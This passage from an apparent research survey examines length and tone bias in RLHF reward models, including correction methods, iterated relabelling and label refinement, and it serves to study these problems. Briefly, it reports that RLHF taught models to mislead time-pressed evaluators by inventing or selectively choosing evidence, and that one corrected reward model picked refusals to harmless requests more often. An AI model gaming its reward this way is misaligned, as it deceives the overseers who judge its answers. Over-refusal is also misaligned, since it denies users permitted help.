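| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, curve removed | Correlation, direction removed | Win rate, curve removed | Win rate, direction removed |
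|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Removing the curve reduced the average size of the correlation across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But within prompts the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and all three Skywork models switched from giving higher scores to longer responses to giving higher scores to shorter ones. Selection depends on the correlation within prompts because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

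The two can diverge because the prompt can influence both length and reward, as with the earlier programming and trivia questions. If questions that draw longer answers also draw higher rewards, subtracting the overall trend penalises the longer answers to every question. If harder problems draw longer solutions but lower rewards, subtracting the trend favours longer solutions. This may have happened on school mathematics, where the four newer reward models favoured longer solutions more strongly after the correction. The accuracy of the Allen model's choices fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

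Wang and colleagues' discrepancy penalty also pools prompts when it compares short responses with long ones, so it could introduce the same error. Applying the penalty to rewards measured relative to each prompt's average might avoid this.

Removing the direction brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five reward models and improved the choices of four. The Allen model's choices got worse even though its correlation almost disappeared, so an improvement on the relevant measure of bias doesn't guarantee better answers.

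Most of these effects are small. The win rate depends partly on length. The researchers didn't measure confidence or sycophancy in the selected responses. They used the curve method at its default strength, although Huang and colleagues had found that a stronger setting worked better on RewardBench. Fein and Lamparth helped develop the method that did better, so an independent retest would be useful.

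### What thirty earlier works measured

*Reward Bias Substitution* surveys 30 works on reducing bias in preference learning. For five of them, there is evidence that answers got worse in at least one setting, though for two of the five the evidence comes from the retest. Twelve report better policies but don't measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The other thirteen don't isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers.

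One failed correction balanced the training data so that length no longer predicted which answer won. Bu and colleagues found that the resulting policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before RLHF. GPT-4o preferred its answers in 25% of comparisons and its opponent's in 45%. Their own method keeps some of the reward for length on prompts that need longer answers, and the policy trained with it beat the ordinary policy by 37% to 28%.

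A bias can reappear on a policy's own responses. Park and colleagues found that a DPO policy's implicit reward was only weakly related to length on familiar preference data, but substantially related to it on responses the policy had written. Even with a length penalty in the loss, length explained 19–37% of the variation in implicit reward on those responses in 11 of 12 settings.

The causal methods of Wang, Liu, Kim, Srivastava and their colleagues are all among the twelve with better policies but incomplete evidence. For RRM, the only such feature measured in the trained policy's responses was length, which the method was meant to correct. CROME's evaluation also covered refusals, and in best-of-N selection CROME chose refusals to harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than the standard reward model did. None of the 30 works measured confidence in a trained policy's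 responses. The reported gains could therefore conceal a change in such a feature, though this doesn't mean that the corrections failed.

### Fresh labels on the policy's own answers

When the policy writes responses the reward model never learned to score, one remedy is to label those responses and retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a large "gold" reward model labelled them in place of people. The researchers then trained a much smaller reward model on the labels and optimised the policy against it with PPO.

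After one round, optimising the policy beyond a KL divergence of about 200 drove its average gold score below zero. By the fourth round this collapse no longer occurred, and the small reward model agreed much better with the gold model on the policy's responses. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Keeping all the comparisons from earlier rounds worked best. This gave the reward model both more data and newer data. The extra data can't fully explain the improvement, because a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 instructions also prevented the collapse, with no more data than in the first round. Labelling responses from a policy that had already been optimised therefore helped.

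Correcting the reward model didn't always undo the policy's earlier overoptimisation. Restarting from the original policy in every round was the most reliable approach. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, it didn't recover, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds.

Relabelling can also fail to restore the comparisons the reward model needs. In the confident-tone example, the optimal policy hedges only about one answer in 22,000. If it writes 2,000 new answers, the chance that any of them is hedged is less than one in ten. Annotators would then compare only confident answers with each other, and their choices would not show the value of confidence. This is another reason to keep the old comparisons. Engineers could also add a hedge to some of the new answers and ask annotators to compare the versions with and without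 it.

Those comparisons would correct the bonus if annotators don't care about tone, because they would pick the confident version only half the time. If annotators share the bias, they would pick it 55% of the time, and the retrained reward model would learn the same bonus of 0.2. Another round of training would then multiply the odds by 22,000 again.

There is evidence that people have this taste. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites studies in which annotators were biased against expressions of uncertainty and noticed fewer factual errors in assertive text. In another study it cites, RLHF taught models to mislead evaluators who were short of time, for example by inventing evidence or choosing it selectively. Human approval rose while correctness hardly changed, so fresh labels from the same evaluators would reward the deception.

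Wolf and colleagues' experiment can't reveal this problem because it used a reward model as the judge and treated that model's preferences as ground truth, as Asghari and colleagues' experiments did.

Engineers can limit the damage from unreliable preference labels by using them to revise the training data. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) uses comparisons to decide whether a model-written response should replace an existing example, and after each round of revisions it retrains the model from scratch with ordinary supervised training. When the comparisons were unreliable, this worked better than DPO, both in simulations and with human judges who had limited time.

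The confident-tone example suggests one reason. If annotators choose between a hedged example and an equally good confident one, they pick the confident one 55% of the time, so about 55% of the examples become confident in one round. Training doesn't amplify this bias into odds of 22,000 to 1, but the bias could still build up over many rounds if the model keeps offering confident replacements.

Wang, Liu, Kim, Srivastava and their colleagues all kept their causal reward models fixed during policy training, while Wolf and colleagues relabelled responses for ordinary reward models. None of these experiments combined a causal correction with repeated relabelling. Combining them would require applying the correction again in every round, because each new set of labels would bring back any bias the annotators share.
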